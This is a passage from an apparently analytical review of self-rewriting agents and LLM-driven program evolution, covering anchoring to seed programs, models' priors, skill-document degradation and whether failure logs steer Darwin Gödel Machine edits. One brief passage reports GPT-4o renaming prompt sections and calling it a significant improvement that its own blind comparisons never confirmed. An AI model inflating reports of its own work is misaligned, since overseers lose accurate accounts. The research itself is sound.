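| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
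| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |

With the first instruction, the model explored about as widely as random mutation did, but with the last it rarely moved away from one structure. The weights were the same each time, so the model's training alone cannot explain the low counts.

Some of the difference comes from the model following instructions. If someone asks for a small mutation to a program of two dozen names, changing one name is a reasonable answer. Random subtree mutation can replace an entire branch, so it is not a fair comparison for such instructions. Many of the 50 wordings ask for slight, minor or small changes, and the 87% figure partly reflects those requests.

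Other differences are harder to explain. Two instructions asked for changes to the program's structure in slightly different words. With the smallest starting program, one led to 28 programs and 7 skeletons, while the other led to 124 programs and 47 skeletons.

The same effect could occur in self-rewriting agents, because people also write their editing instructions. The Darwin Gödel Machine's prompt, for example, favoured small changes to existing tools. An agent that keeps its structure under such a prompt may only be following instructions.

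#### Differences between models

Gurkan and colleagues also tested seven model configurations with those four instructions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 explored least, producing as few as 6 programs and a single skeleton in 300 edits. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with reasoning explored most, producing up to 301 programs and 225 skeletons, which is more than random mutation produced. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite each ran with and without reasoning, and both explored more with it.

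Models that explored widely under one instruction generally did so under the others, which is consistent with the tendency coming from the model. But each combination of model and instruction had only one chain, the models had different token limits, and GPT-5 Mini without reasoning needed extra attempts to produce valid programs. The large gap between the models that explored most and least is therefore more reliable than the exact ranking.

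### Did the chains return to a favourite form or never leave the seed?

A low skeleton count could mean that the model moved to a form it tends to produce, or that it kept the seed's form. The published counts appear to include the seed, since the highest is 301 programs after 300 edits. If so, a chain with only one skeleton kept the seed's structure throughout.

That changes what the most extreme results mean. Claude Sonnet 4's single skeleton was the seed's, and so were most of the skeletons behind the average of 1.7 for the "small mutation" instruction. Gurkan and colleagues had generated the seeds at random, so they were programs nobody would write on purpose. A model with a strong prior toward certain forms would have replaced them. These chains are therefore evidence of anchoring, or of an instruction to change little, rather than of a prior.

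The chains with 5 to 20 skeletons are more ambiguous. They left the seed's structure, but Gurkan and colleagues do not report whether chains from different seeds produced the same skeletons or how far the final programs were from their seeds.

The seed's size had little effect on the number of program structures, or skeletons. The smallest seed was the single command `MOVE_FORWARD`, while the largest had about 60 names. By the counts in the appendix, the median number of skeletons was 7 for the small seed, 5 for the medium one and 9 for the large one. The median number of distinct programs rose with seed size, from 37 to 40 to 150. A longer program has more names to swap, which allows more variations on the same skeleton.

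The grid-world language has no variables or functions, and models have been trained on far more Python. So it is unclear how well the numbers apply to an agent's scaffold.

### Refactoring the same Java files five times

In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) tested repeated rewriting on ordinary code. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to make each of 230 Java files from an educational collection of algorithms more readable by refactoring it, which means reorganising the code without changing what it does. They repeated the request five times, giving the model only the latest version each time.

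The first rewrite left 45% of the lines unchanged. In the next four, the share rose to 76%, 86%, 89% and 92%. Over the five rounds, the average file grew from 58 to 73 lines of code and from 3.1 to about 6 methods (named blocks of code a program can call). Nearly all the comments in the code disappeared.

People had written these files to follow good practice, yet GPT-5.1 immediately changed more than half the lines. The code then settled into a form with more and shorter methods than the original. This fits a prior toward certain program forms much better than anchoring to the starting code. Someone who saw only the last two versions would find 92% of the lines unchanged and might wrongly conclude that the code had stayed close to its template.

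However, the model was asked to make the code easier to read, so the algorithm was supposed to stay the same. The experiment shows that the model prefers a certain way of organising code, but not that it prefers one algorithm over another.

#### Three versions of each file

Peitek and colleagues also started from two altered versions of each file, one with meaningless names and comments and one with no comments. If rewriting leads to a common form, the original and the two altered versions should become more alike.

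Peitek and colleagues measured similarity on a scale where 1 means identical, counting only the lines that differed. All three pairs of versions ended close to 0.87. The original and the version without comments had started at 0.98 and became less alike, while another pair rose only from 0.85 to 0.87. Peitek and colleagues conclude that the versions converged on similar code, but if all three were heading for the same text, every pair should have moved towards 1. A score of 0.87 may just be the usual similarity between two rewrites of the same program.

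The number of methods is better evidence, because it rose from 3.1 to about 6 in all three versions. But the versions began with the same code structure and differed only in names and comments, so we can't infer from them what would happen to files with different designs.

Here too, the result depended on the instruction. The general request led to stable code, but when Peitek and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to pay special attention to names, it kept renaming things, which affected about 20% of the lines per round even in the later rounds, though it added few methods.

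### Rewriting expert instructions thirty times

The most direct test of the prior uses text procedures rather than code. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied skills, which are short documents that tell an agent how to do a particular kind of task. Six models each rewrote expert-written skills thirty times. They were told to find problems and improve the document, but received no tasks, test results or comments.

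Guo and colleagues measured the prior separately. They asked each model to write ten skills on the same topic without seeing the expert's document, and used these as samples of what the model would write unaided. They then calculated how far any document was from those samples:

distance = (average distance from the document to the ten samples) / (average distance between two samples)

A document with a score of 1 is as similar to the samples as the samples are to each other. The score is based on a comparison of words that gives extra weight to distinctive ones, such as commands and file paths.

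The expert skills averaged 1.37 at the start, 1.19 after five rounds of rewriting, and 1.22 after thirty. The documents moved about halfway towards the model's own writing and then stopped. Ten of the models' chains on two sets of skills were each run twice more, and the repeats followed almost the same path, so the drift was not peculiar to one run.

#### What the documents lost

Guo and colleagues divided each expert skill into items, such as paragraphs, list entries and blocks of code, and counted how many of the ten samples contained each item's content. After thirty rounds, 84.2% of the items found in all ten samples remained, compared with 23.1% of those found in none.

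Much of this loss came in the first rewrite, which removed about 40% of the items that the model had never written unaided, averaged over the three sets of tasks. Each later round removed roughly 3% of those that remained. These items seldom came back. On SkillsBench, a set of 87 practical tasks, only 6% of those lost in the first rewrite were present again at the end, compared with 30% of the other lost items.

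A language model judged whether each item had survived. Two other models repeated the judgments on a sample and also found much heavier losses among the unfamiliar items. Models may simply be dropping specific details. This is harder to rule out because specific details are also what models are least likely to write from a one-sentence topic, so both explanations predict the same losses.

The rewritten skills were worse. On SkillsBench, the average pass rate fell from 40.2% with the expert skills to 25.7% after thirty rounds. On a set of logic questions, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.4%, about the same as with no skill.

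Guo and colleagues tested whether the lost content was responsible by restoring some of it. Restoring only the items absent from all ten samples raised the SkillsBench pass rate by 8.8 percentage points, compared with 4.4 points for restoring only the other lost items. For two of the models, they also removed equal amounts of text from the original skills. Removing items absent from the samples lowered the pass rate by 4.6 points, while removing other items raised it by 0.6 points.

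In this case, moving away from the template did harm. The expert's document was useful largely because it contained things the model would not have written, and repeated rewriting removed them.

Using a different model as the editor would not necessarily help. For any pair of models, 82% of the items missing from one model's samples were also missing from the other's, compared with 48% if the two sets were unrelated. When Guo and colleagues exchanged rewritten skills between two models, both models still did worse than with the original skills. In systems where every model has probably learned from similar public code, a shared preference would look like a good design that several models had found independently.

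### Models that revise their own system prompts

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), six models each started with an empty system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), whereas the skill experiment started from detailed documents. Each model could draft a new prompt, test it in conversations with itself, and either adopt it or declare that it had finished. Most runs had a limit of 20 versions.

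The models had one of three goals, with three runs for each combination of model and goal. One instruction set no goal, another asked the model to make itself happier, and the third asked it to make itself better. The table shows how many runs ended because the model chose to stop:

| Model | No goal | Happier | Better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
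| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 9 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 9 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 9 |

Stroganov concludes that stopping is more strongly associated with the model than with its goal. The totals support this, ranging from 1 of 9 to 9 of 9 runs across models and from 7 of 18 to 15 of 18 across goals. For Grok-4 and GPT-5.1, though, whether a run stopped depended entirely on the goal. Each combination of model and goal had only three runs, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single rate.

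The models that always stopped also discarded many of their own drafts. Claude Opus 4.5 discarded 71.6% of the prompts it drafted, compared with 3.6% for GPT-4o. Rejecting changes can keep a design from changing just as effectively as proposing similar ones.

#### Changing the words and keeping the form

Stopping early does not show that a model returns to the same forms. The runs that continued are more informative on that point.

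In GPT-4o's runs with the "better" goal, typically about 30% of the distinct words in each version were new. The prompt still stayed at roughly 200 to 300 words in one GPT-4o run that Stroganov let continue to version 101. Between versions 49 and 50 of that run, the model kept all eight sections and changed their labels, replacing "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" with "Dynamic", and described the result as a significant improvement.

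To test such claims, Stroganov took 20 changes from across the run and generated answers with the prompts before and after each one. GPT-4o itself compared the answers without knowing which was which, then compared them again in the opposite order. It never preferred the same answer both times. This shows only that the model could not detect its own improvements, and a different judge might have detected them.

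Gemini-3 Pro changed much more from one version to the next but still repeated itself. In one run with the "happier" goal, it gave itself named characters, including the Weaver in versions 10, 14 and 19, and the Gardener or a close variant in versions 5, 11, 15 and 20. Each new prompt included criticism of the previous character. Gemini returned to characters it had already rejected even though, unlike the grid-world model, it had a message from its predecessor explaining the last change.

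#### Evidence of a prior in the final prompts

These runs had no template to copy, so something else must explain why their final prompts resemble each other. Stroganov compared the values the prompts mentioned, such as honesty or safety. The average overlap was 0.59 between runs of the same model and 0.48 between runs of different models, where 1 means identical sets of values. The difference is statistically clear but small.

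Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without any rewriting. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's. This supports the idea that each model has a prior for the content of its prompts, although each provider's hidden default instructions could have the same effect. The result can't show whether models anchor to their starting text, because the starting prompt was empty.

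### How the seed and the prior can both matter

Anchoring and a prior can act on the same chain, with the seed dominating at first and the prior later. A simple model shows how. Suppose each edit has a probability r of replacing the program's structure with one drawn from the model's prior, and otherwise copies the parent's structure. After n edits, the probability that the program has form f is

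P<sub>n</sub>(f) = (1 − r)<sup>n</sup> × S(f) + (1 − (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>) × prior(f)

where S(f) is 1 if f is the seed's form and 0 otherwise. The first term is the influence of the seed, which shrinks with every edit.

For example, let r be 5%, and suppose that a model drawing from its prior writes a loop 90% of the time and a program that requests many solutions in parallel 10% of the time. The table shows the chance of ending with a loop:

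| Seed | After 3 edits | After 80 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | 99% | 90% |
| Parallel program | 13% | 89% |

The seed determines almost everything about an agent's code after three edits but hardly matters after eighty. The best Mendel Gödel Machine agent on Polyglot was three edits from its seed, so even a strong prior toward certain program forms in the language model might have had too few edits to become visible.

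A more general version of this idea comes from the theory of iterated learning, which Guo and colleagues cite. It describes a chain of learners in which each one studies the previous learner's output, forms a hypothesis and produces output for the next. Suppose the learners share a prior p(h) over hypotheses, and each picks a hypothesis h′ with the probability that Bayes' rule gives it after seeing the data d. If the current hypothesis already follows the prior, the next one does too:

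Σ<sub>h</sub> p(h) Σ<sub>d</sub> p(d | h) p(h′ | d) = Σ<sub>d</sub> p(d) p(h′ | d) = p(h′)

Under mild conditions, the outputs of a long enough chain of learners no longer depend on the starting point and reflect only what the learners were inclined to believe.

Real rewriting does not follow this theory exactly. The expert skills stopped about halfway to the models' own writing, and nearly a quarter of the unfamiliar items survived thirty rounds. If every edit were equally likely to replace any part of a document, the distance to the models' own writing should have kept falling. Some of the original seems to persist much longer than the rest, so the study that gives the strongest support for a prior also contains evidence of anchoring.

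That study is the strongest evidence because Guo and colleagues sampled the prior independently and measured movement towards it. The Java files also support a prior, since the code moved away from a good human template before it settled. The best evidence for anchoring is the grid-world chains that kept a randomly generated structure for 300 edits, although some of their instructions asked for small changes. The low skeleton counts in the other chains fit either explanation.

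## How much does the starting program decide where the search ends?

An agent's code could stay close to its starting program simply because the model writes each change with the previous version in its context, and continuing that version's structure is easiest. If so, the code should still reflect the choice of starting program many rounds later.

Several groups have each compared different starting programs on the same problem. They were evolving programs for tasks such as ranking documents or planning, not agents that rewrite themselves.

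### How shown code could hold a design in place

A language model generates each word based on what is already in its context, so a program in the prompt makes the same names, functions and order of steps more likely in the reply. The reply format can strengthen this effect. *RankEvolve* (Nian, Park and colleagues, 2026) used a model to improve document-ranking programs of about 300 lines. The model returns only replacements for the passages it changes, and every other line stays without being rewritten. Changing the overall design therefore means writing most of the program again.

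Large rewrites also break more often than small edits. Suppose each new line has a 0.2% chance of containing a fatal error. A ten-line edit then works 98% of the time, and a 300-line rewrite only 55%. Small edits would therefore survive more often even if the model had no tendency to copy existing code.

The prompt may also repeat the old structure. Each of Nian and colleagues' prompts contains nine programs descended from the seed: the parent, the four best programs from the same part of the population, and four random ones.

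Gungordu, Tursucular and colleagues (2026) warn in *EPOCH* that "self-reinforcing prompting" can fill a search with minor variants of its best program. Their system evolves rules for problems such as finding short delivery routes, and it rebuilds its pool of programs when progress stops. The rebuilt pool always includes the starting program, so its code can reappear in later prompts. They give the risk of self-reinforcing prompting as a reason for this design but do not test that risk separately. Some of their prompts also tell the model to preserve a program's core mechanism, which would produce close copies by itself.

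A direct test would give one model the same instructions with each of two starting programs that score equally but differ in structure, then compare the results with what the model writes from a description alone. Comparing starting programs without these controls is a weaker test, because changing the program usually also changes the starting score, the room for improvement or what the model may edit.

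*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives some informal evidence from evolving algorithms for ten computer-systems problems. In one problem, about moving data cheaply between clouds, the model wasted rounds adjusting the simulator's internal code when the prompt included it. In another, about ordering database transactions, hints about processing them in batches led to worse designs, and the search found a 30% faster method without the hints. Both observations suggest that a model works on whatever the prompt contains, but neither measures how much structure it copies.

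### Design fixation in people and in ChatGPT

Human designers have a similar habit, which researchers call design fixation. They tend to reproduce the features of an example they have seen, or cling to one concept, when other solutions are available.

In *ChatGPT as an inventor*, Ege, Øvrebø and colleagues (2024) reported fixation in a language model. In October 2023, ChatGPT directed two engineers in a 48-hour contest to build a foam-dart launcher, and came second of six teams. It kept refining a spring launcher after the gains had levelled off, and changed concept only when the engineers asked to try another of its original ideas. While testing prompts before the contest, Ege and colleagues had removed a list of workshop equipment because ChatGPT often fixated on the last machine in it. If the list ended with a laser cutter, for example, ChatGPT proposed laser-cutting the prototypes.

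That last observation is close to the shown-code idea, since the designs changed when the text in the prompt changed. But it was informal, and the contest had only one ChatGPT team. ChatGPT also dropped its first concept, an air-powered launcher, as soon as a part did not fit, and the winning team used air power.

### One strong seed or several different ones

The clearest case of a seed limiting a search comes from a problem that Cheng and colleagues call LLM-SQL. A database query can send each row of a table to a language model. When consecutive prompts begin with the same text, the system can reuse earlier computation, so a good order of rows and columns saves money. The evolved program chooses the order, and its score is

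score = 0.95 × (share of text reused) + 0.05 × 1/(1 + runtime)

The search stalled when it started from a very simple program that never reordered columns, and it did not produce a version that used different column orders for different rows. Starting from the best published algorithm, which already varies the order by row, the search produced a version about three times as fast within 100 rounds.

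The strong seed also had a drawback. The search tool, OpenEvolve, divides its programs into groups called islands, which evolve mostly separately. Scores never passed 0.74 when every island started from the published algorithm, but one island reached 0.7755 when the islands started from programs with different structures.

The scoring formula may explain part of that cap. The published algorithm scores 0.692 and the speed term adds at most 0.05, so a search that only made the algorithm faster could not score above 0.742. The varied seeds also brought new information. Some used statistics about how often values repeat in a column, so the gain may come from the ideas in the seeds rather than from their variety.

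A search from one starting program can also end above 0.74. *HARNESSTTT* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write scaffolds for a second, frozen model, which edits the task program. On the same problem, from a single seed scoring 0.686, the system reached 0.742 with a small model and 0.968 with a larger one. The 0.968 should be treated with some caution, because the paper reports this task with caveats and excludes it from one of its summary counts. Still, a stronger search method may remove a limit seen with another method.

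Another of Cheng and colleagues' problems is to finish a computing job before a deadline using cheap cloud machines that can be taken away at any moment. The search got better results when it started from a weaker, greedy policy, which uses the cheap machines until the deadline is in danger, than when it started from the best published policy. The policy that evolved from the greedy one saved about 6% more than the published policy.

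### A blank seed against an expert one

In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) compared two extreme seeds over more runs. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and a heuristic estimates how close each situation is to that goal. One seed, "blind", gives almost no guidance. The other, FF, is a well-established heuristic that solves a simplified problem, in which actions never undo anything, and uses the cost of that solution as its estimate.

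Each seed had nine runs of 320 rounds. The final training scores ranged from 0.528 to 0.606 for the blind seed and from 0.543 to 0.586 for FF. The three best runs and the worst run all started from the blind seed. If the seed made no difference, the top three of the eighteen runs would all come from the blind seed about 10% of the time, so its advantage is only suggestive.

The programs differ more clearly than their scores. The best program from the FF seed returns exactly the same estimates as FF, only faster. It solved 352 of 720 new planning tasks, compared with 350 for FF. The best program from the blind seed solved 368. It is also a variant of FF, with added penalties for conflicting actions, although the prompts did not contain FF. Gestrin and Seipp conclude that the models had memorised the algorithm, which means that the models' prior knowledge supplied what the seed lacked. Another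 run from the blind seed produced a different kind of heuristic, which is based on how each variable can move towards its goal value and solved 333 tasks.

A weak seed doesn't guarantee an original design. Cheng and colleagues started a search from a program that scheduled database transactions at random. The search arrived at the best published method, probably because the model's training data included it.

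Being shown FF's code is one possible reason the FF runs stayed with FF, and the time limits and scoring are another. The time limit on each training problem was at least 1.3 times as long as FF needs, so FF solved all of them from the start. Solving problems counts for a quarter of the score and speed for the rest. Since FF already had full marks for solving, only faster solving could raise the score, and an obvious way to solve faster is to speed up the existing code.

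### Do different seeds end in the same place?

Ma and colleagues ran their system from two starting programs on the second autocorrelation inequality, an optimisation problem where a higher score is better. Over 15 rounds, the score rose from 0.896 to 0.922 with the default program and from 0.909 to 0.930 with a stronger, hand-designed one. The gap shrank from 0.013 to 0.007, so roughly half of the initial lead remained.

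Starting from the default seed seems to delay the search more than it permanently limits the score. The default run passed the strong seed's starting score by round 3 but was still 0.007 behind the strong-seed run at round 15. That gap is small compared with the differences between searches, and there was only one run per seed. In the main results, a 20-round search from the default seed reached 0.934, above the strong seed's score after 15 rounds.

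A much better starting program gave a longer-lasting advantage. Ma and colleagues started from a program that another system had already evolved to a score of 0.941 and reached 0.948, with almost all of the gain in the first round.

These figures compare scores, but *RankEvolve* also lets us compare code. Nian and colleagues started from two classic formulas for ranking documents. BM25 adds up the query words found in a document, giving more weight to rare words and adjusting for the document's length. Query likelihood treats each document as a source of random words and calculates the probability that the source would produce the query.

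Both searches produced programs that limit the effect of repeated words, discount very common ones, reward documents that match more of the query, and correct gently for length. But the programs have different structures. The one that started from BM25 multiplies its evidence by a series of small adjustments and compares words, word fragments and word pairs separately. The one that started from query likelihood still adds up probabilities, with added bonuses and penalties.

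Nian and colleagues suggest that the shared principles may be basic requirements of good ranking or ideas the model absorbed in training. Either way, the seed influenced the structure more than the principles. Its influence also varied, since the same model and procedure largely rebuilt one formula but kept the core of the other. The BM25 search ran for 300 steps and the other for 200, which may explain some of the difference.

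### Three seeds with the same behaviour

In a further experiment, Nian and colleagues wrote BM25 in three ways. All three programs ranked documents identically at the start, so none had a head start in score. They differed in how much the model could change:

| Seed | What the model could change | Steps | Score on 12 datasets used in the search | Score on 16 new datasets | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
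| BM25 before any changes | – | 0 | 40.30 | 49.77 | 57 ms |
| Constrained | Settings and a choice of ready-made parts | 200 | 42.87 | 50.47 | 59 ms |
| Composable | The formula in each part, but not the order of the parts | 200 | 43.31 | 51.33 | 111 ms |
| Freeform | Everything except the interface to the evaluator | 200 | 44.35 | 51.20 | 172 ms |
| Freeform, longer search | The same | 300 | 44.58 | 52.22 | 649 ms |

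More freedom in the starting program led to steadily higher scores on the datasets used in the search. Nian and colleagues conclude that the same is true on new data, but there the composable seed was slightly ahead of the freeform one after equal numbers of steps, and the freeform seed took the lead only with 100 extra steps. The freeform seed's final program is also about eleven times slower than BM25, although speed was not part of the score.

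The experiment shows that a seed's influence goes beyond its behaviour. But the seeds came with different permissions for what the model could change, so the experiment can't show that reading the code caused the difference. A model that may only adjust settings will keep the formula, however the code it reads affects it.

### Fixed templates and free-form code

A ready-made structure may help some models but not others. In *Toward Agentic Robotics*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models write control programs for simulated robots, either as free-form Python or by filling in one of five fixed templates. One template was a list of condition–action rules, and another was a behaviour tree, which arranges actions and checks in a branching order.

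The templates helped the weakest of the three models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and all of the statistically significant changes in its results were improvements. They mostly hurt Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and they held Opus back particularly when the robot's task differed from the familiar version. The stronger models tended to organise their free-form code into compact programs that track the current stage of the task, so they had less need for a template.

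Lai and colleagues compared these programs before any rounds of revision, and a model must follow a template but can usually change a seed, so the result doesn't show whether a model would have abandoned the structure later. It does suggest that a seed that helps a weak model could limit a strong one, so findings about the best seed may not apply to the next generation of models.

### When a strong seed helps and when it narrows the search

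A strong seed saves the rounds it would take to reach its level, but it can also narrow the search, because a new design usually starts out rough. Suppose the first working version of a new design scores 0.60. It beats a weak seed at 0.50 and becomes a natural starting point for later rounds, but it looks like a failure next to a strong seed at 0.70, even if a few repairs would have raised its score to 0.78.

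A simple formula shows how the two effects trade off. Let c be the best score that edits to a given seed are likely to reach, s<sub>0</sub> the seed's own score, and k the share of the remaining distance that each round covers. After n rounds, the score is

s<sub>n</sub> = c − (c − s<sub>0</sub>)(1 − k)<sup>n</sup>

Take k = 5%, a strong seed with s<sub>0</sub> = 0.70 and c = 0.74, and a weak seed with s<sub>0</sub> = 0.50 and c = 0.78:

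| Rounds | Strong seed | Weak seed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.716 | 0.612 |
| 35 | 0.733 | 0.733 |
| 100 | 0.740 | 0.778 |

If the weak seed has the higher ceiling, the strong seed is the better choice for searches shorter than about 35 rounds, and the weak seed is better for longer ones. The simple LLM-SQL seed apparently did not have a higher ceiling, and it stalled. If the ceilings are equal, the strong seed stays ahead by a shrinking margin, as in Ma and colleagues' 15-round comparison. At the rate they observed, the gap would take about 60 rounds to fall to 0.001.

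Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with three to five different programs, which avoids having to guess in advance how far each one can be improved. The LLM-SQL result supports this, but it covers only one problem.

A self-rewriting agent can't start out almost blank, as a planning heuristic can, because it must already be able to edit code. Its seed therefore needs a model, some tools and a way to run them. Its lineages can also be short, and after only a few edits most of the seed's design would remain whether or not the prompt anchored the model to it.

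## Do observed failures steer the rewrites, or does selection do the work?

Most self-rewriting systems supply evidence of a failure before the editor changes any code. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 usually gets the log of one failed task. If this evidence steers the edits, an agent can escape a poor design, because failures that the design causes should lead to proposals to replace it. If the evidence has little influence, the process is closer to mutation followed by selection, and the agent can reach only designs that its editor would have suggested without it.

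An agent's score could rise because observed failures steer its rewrites or because selection keeps the better ones. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) looked at individual edits instead of scores, using the Darwin Gödel Machine's public logs and experiments with small models.

### Does an edit repair the failure that prompted it?

The central measure is directedness. For one edit,

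directedness = R − (share of the parent's other failures that the child solves)

where R is 1 if the child solves the task that prompted the edit and 0 if it does not.

Suppose the parent fails ten tasks and the child solves four of them. If the task that prompted the edit is among the four, directedness is 1 − 3/9, or 0.67. If it is not, directedness is 0 − 4/9, or −0.44. An edit that ignored the failure would still repair it 40% of the time, so directedness over many such edits would average 0.4 × 0.67 − 0.6 × 0.44 = 0. An average clearly above zero means that the failures influenced the edits.

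This reasoning holds only if the failed task is chosen at random. If o1 chose the task, it might pick one that the parent had nearly solved, and almost any working edit would fix such a task more often than the rest. A randomly chosen task is no easier on average than the other failed tasks, so there is no need to estimate how hard each one is. The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses its failed tasks at random. This reasoning follows Luria and Delbrück's 1943 experiment on whether bacteria mutate in response to a virus or independently of it.

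Edits in one run are not independent, since earlier results affect which agents become parents. He therefore used a test that works like a series of fair bets. Let q be the share of the parent's failures that the child solves, counting the one that prompted the edit. Starting from a stake of 1, each edit multiplies the stake by

1 + λ(R − q)

where λ sets the size of the bet. In the example above, q is 0.4. With λ = 0.5, the stake grows by a factor of 1.3 if the child solves the chosen task and shrinks by a factor of 0.8 if it does not. Without any steering, the expected factor is 0.4 × 1.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 1, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The final figure, called an e-value, is an average over twenty values of λ.

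### Results from the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs

The logs cover runs of the full system, of the version with a fixed editor, and of the version without an archive, each on SWE-bench and Polyglot. The analysis included edits that started from a failed task and produced a working child, which the evaluator then tested on the same task.

Of the 145 qualifying edits, 12 (8.3%) repaired the task that prompted them, fewer than the 16.4 expected by chance (the sum of q over all the edits). By comparison, the children solved 11.6% of their parents' other failures. The stake ended at 0.15, far below 20.

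The 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to +2.0 percentage points. It includes zero, so it doesn't show that the edits avoided their targets. But it makes strong steering unlikely, and the test would have detected an 8-point advantage 89% of the time. The result depends on pooling the runs. The full system's SWE-bench run had only 23 qualifying edits, and none repaired its target, compared with 2.8 expected.

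An edit could also help with other tasks in the target's programming language or repository without solving the target itself. On Polyglot, children solved their parents' other failures in the target's language 6.0 points more often than failures in other languages. Redrawing the targets at random gave a gap of 5.4 points, so the original gap was almost entirely due to chance. The same comparison by repository on SWE-bench also showed no effect.

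The proposals seem only loosely tied to the failures that prompted them. Early in the SWE-bench run, three different failures, from two repositories and two parent agents, led to the same proposal to let the edit tool change a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. When the texts were compared using embeddings, a proposal was more similar to its own failed task than to another of the parent's failures 58% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The agent that writes the code receives only the proposal, not the failed task.

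This is partly by design, since the diagnosis prompt asks for a general improvement. But even a general improvement that removes the cause of one failure should usually fix that failure more reliably than another chosen at random, unless all the failures have the same cause.

#### An edit can help without being directed

That exception may apply here. Having to rewrite whole files makes any task with long files harder. A better edit tool would help with many failures at once, so directedness would be close to zero even if o1 had diagnosed every failure correctly.

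He works this out in a small mathematical model. In its simplest case, an agent's failures have k equally common causes, all of which the editor can reach. If the editor identifies the right cause with probability a, and removing a cause fixes each of its failures with probability s, then

average directedness = a × s × (1 − 1/k)

Even a perfect editor has zero directedness when all the failures share one cause, but it reaches 0.9 when there are ten causes. Directedness is also zero if rewriting the code can't fix the causes, for example because the frozen model lacks the necessary knowledge. About 17% of the failures in the main SWE-bench run had an obvious sign of a scaffold problem, such as an empty answer or an overflowing context, though others may also have been fixable.

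The logs therefore show that the edits were not tailored to their failures. They don't show whether o1 misread the failures or found the same problem behind many of them.

The edits changed many results. In the main SWE-bench run, a typical edit repaired about seven of the 58 tasks and broke about six. Wang and colleagues found the same mixture of gains and losses in finished agents. The average edit raised the score by 1.1 points. With 39 edits and a standard deviation of 7.2 points, the standard error is about 1.2 points, so the true average could be slightly negative or as high as about 3 points.

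### How often does an edit leave a working agent?

The full system and the fixed-editor version differed more in viability, the share of attempts that produced a working agent. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts succeeded when agents edited themselves and 33% when the seed agent made every edit. On Polyglot, the figures were 75% and 23%.

The SWE-bench gap grew during the runs. Viability rose from 43% in the first half to 55% in the second with self-editing, but fell from 42% to 23% with the fixed editor. The fixed editor may have done worse because it still had the seed's crude file tool while the code it had to modify grew longer, but nobody has tested this.

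Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that scores better on coding tasks will also be better at modifying itself. The viability figures support part of this, but in the main run the gain from an edit did not increase with the parent's score, and the average gain fell by 2.1 points per ten generations. Self-editing seems to have produced more working candidates but not better ones. Viability can't exceed 100%, so an increase from 43% can multiply the number of working agents by 2.3 at most.

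#### Edits with an assigned goal

On SWE-bench, the program sometimes replaced the failed task with a goal the designers had written, such as stopping the agent from submitting empty patches or exceeding the model's context limit.

These goals did seem to steer the edits that worked. All eight working children with the empty-patch goal submitted fewer empty patches than their parents, and all six with the context goal hit the limit less often. The evaluator had tested each of these children on at least 50 tasks. But only 18% of attempts with the context goal produced such a child, compared with 40% of other attempts. When failed attempts are counted, a working agent with less of the problem was 10 percentage points more likely with the empty-patch goal and 3 points more likely with the context goal, but either difference could be due to chance.

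An explicit goal may therefore change what an edit does and make the edit more likely to break the agent, but with only 25 and 34 attempts, the evidence is weak.

### Can selection alone produce the rise in score?

If the average edit gains so little, something else must explain the rise from 20% to 50%. Selection can explain it as long as the edits vary in their effect, even if the average effect is zero.

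If the true effects of edits are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 6.4 points, the best of eight edits will gain about 9 points on average, because the largest of eight draws lies about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. Three rounds of choosing the best of eight would raise a score from 20% to about 47% and use 24 working agents, fewer than the 39 in the main SWE-bench run.

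The figure of 6.4 points comes from the logs. Measured changes in the main run had a standard deviation of 7.2 points, but some of that was noise from testing. He estimated the noise at 3.3 points from the run without an archive, on the assumption that its edits had no real effect, and removed it:

√(7.2² − 3.3²) ≈ 6.4

He then simulated each SWE-bench run 2,000 times, using the run's own viability, its estimated noise and the Darwin Gödel Machine's rules for choosing parents and keeping children. Each simulated edit had an average effect of zero, and the effects became smaller as the score approached 100%.

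| Version | Median best score in simulation | Middle 90% of simulations | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 51% | 37–65% | 50% |
| Fixed editor | 44% | 31–59% | 39% |
| No archive | 24% | 23–27% | 23% |

The simulated medians are close to the real results, so selection among edits with no average benefit could have produced the rise, though this does not prove that it did. The simulation used quantities measured in the same runs it was meant to reproduce, and its range for the full system is wide enough to fit many outcomes. The match for the version without an archive is nearly automatic, because the simulation gave that version's edits no real effect at all. If tests of stronger agents are noisier than tests of weak ones, the real spread in the main run was below 6.4 points, and there was less real variation for selection to act on.

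The run without an archive is more useful as a test of how much the average edit helps. Each working child replaced its parent whatever its score, so changes that lowered the score were kept. The run's best score in 80 rounds was 23.3%. If each working edit had gained more than about half a point on average, the score would probably have risen further. That run, at least, showed no steady improvement that selection could have sped up.

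### When does relevant feedback steer an edit?

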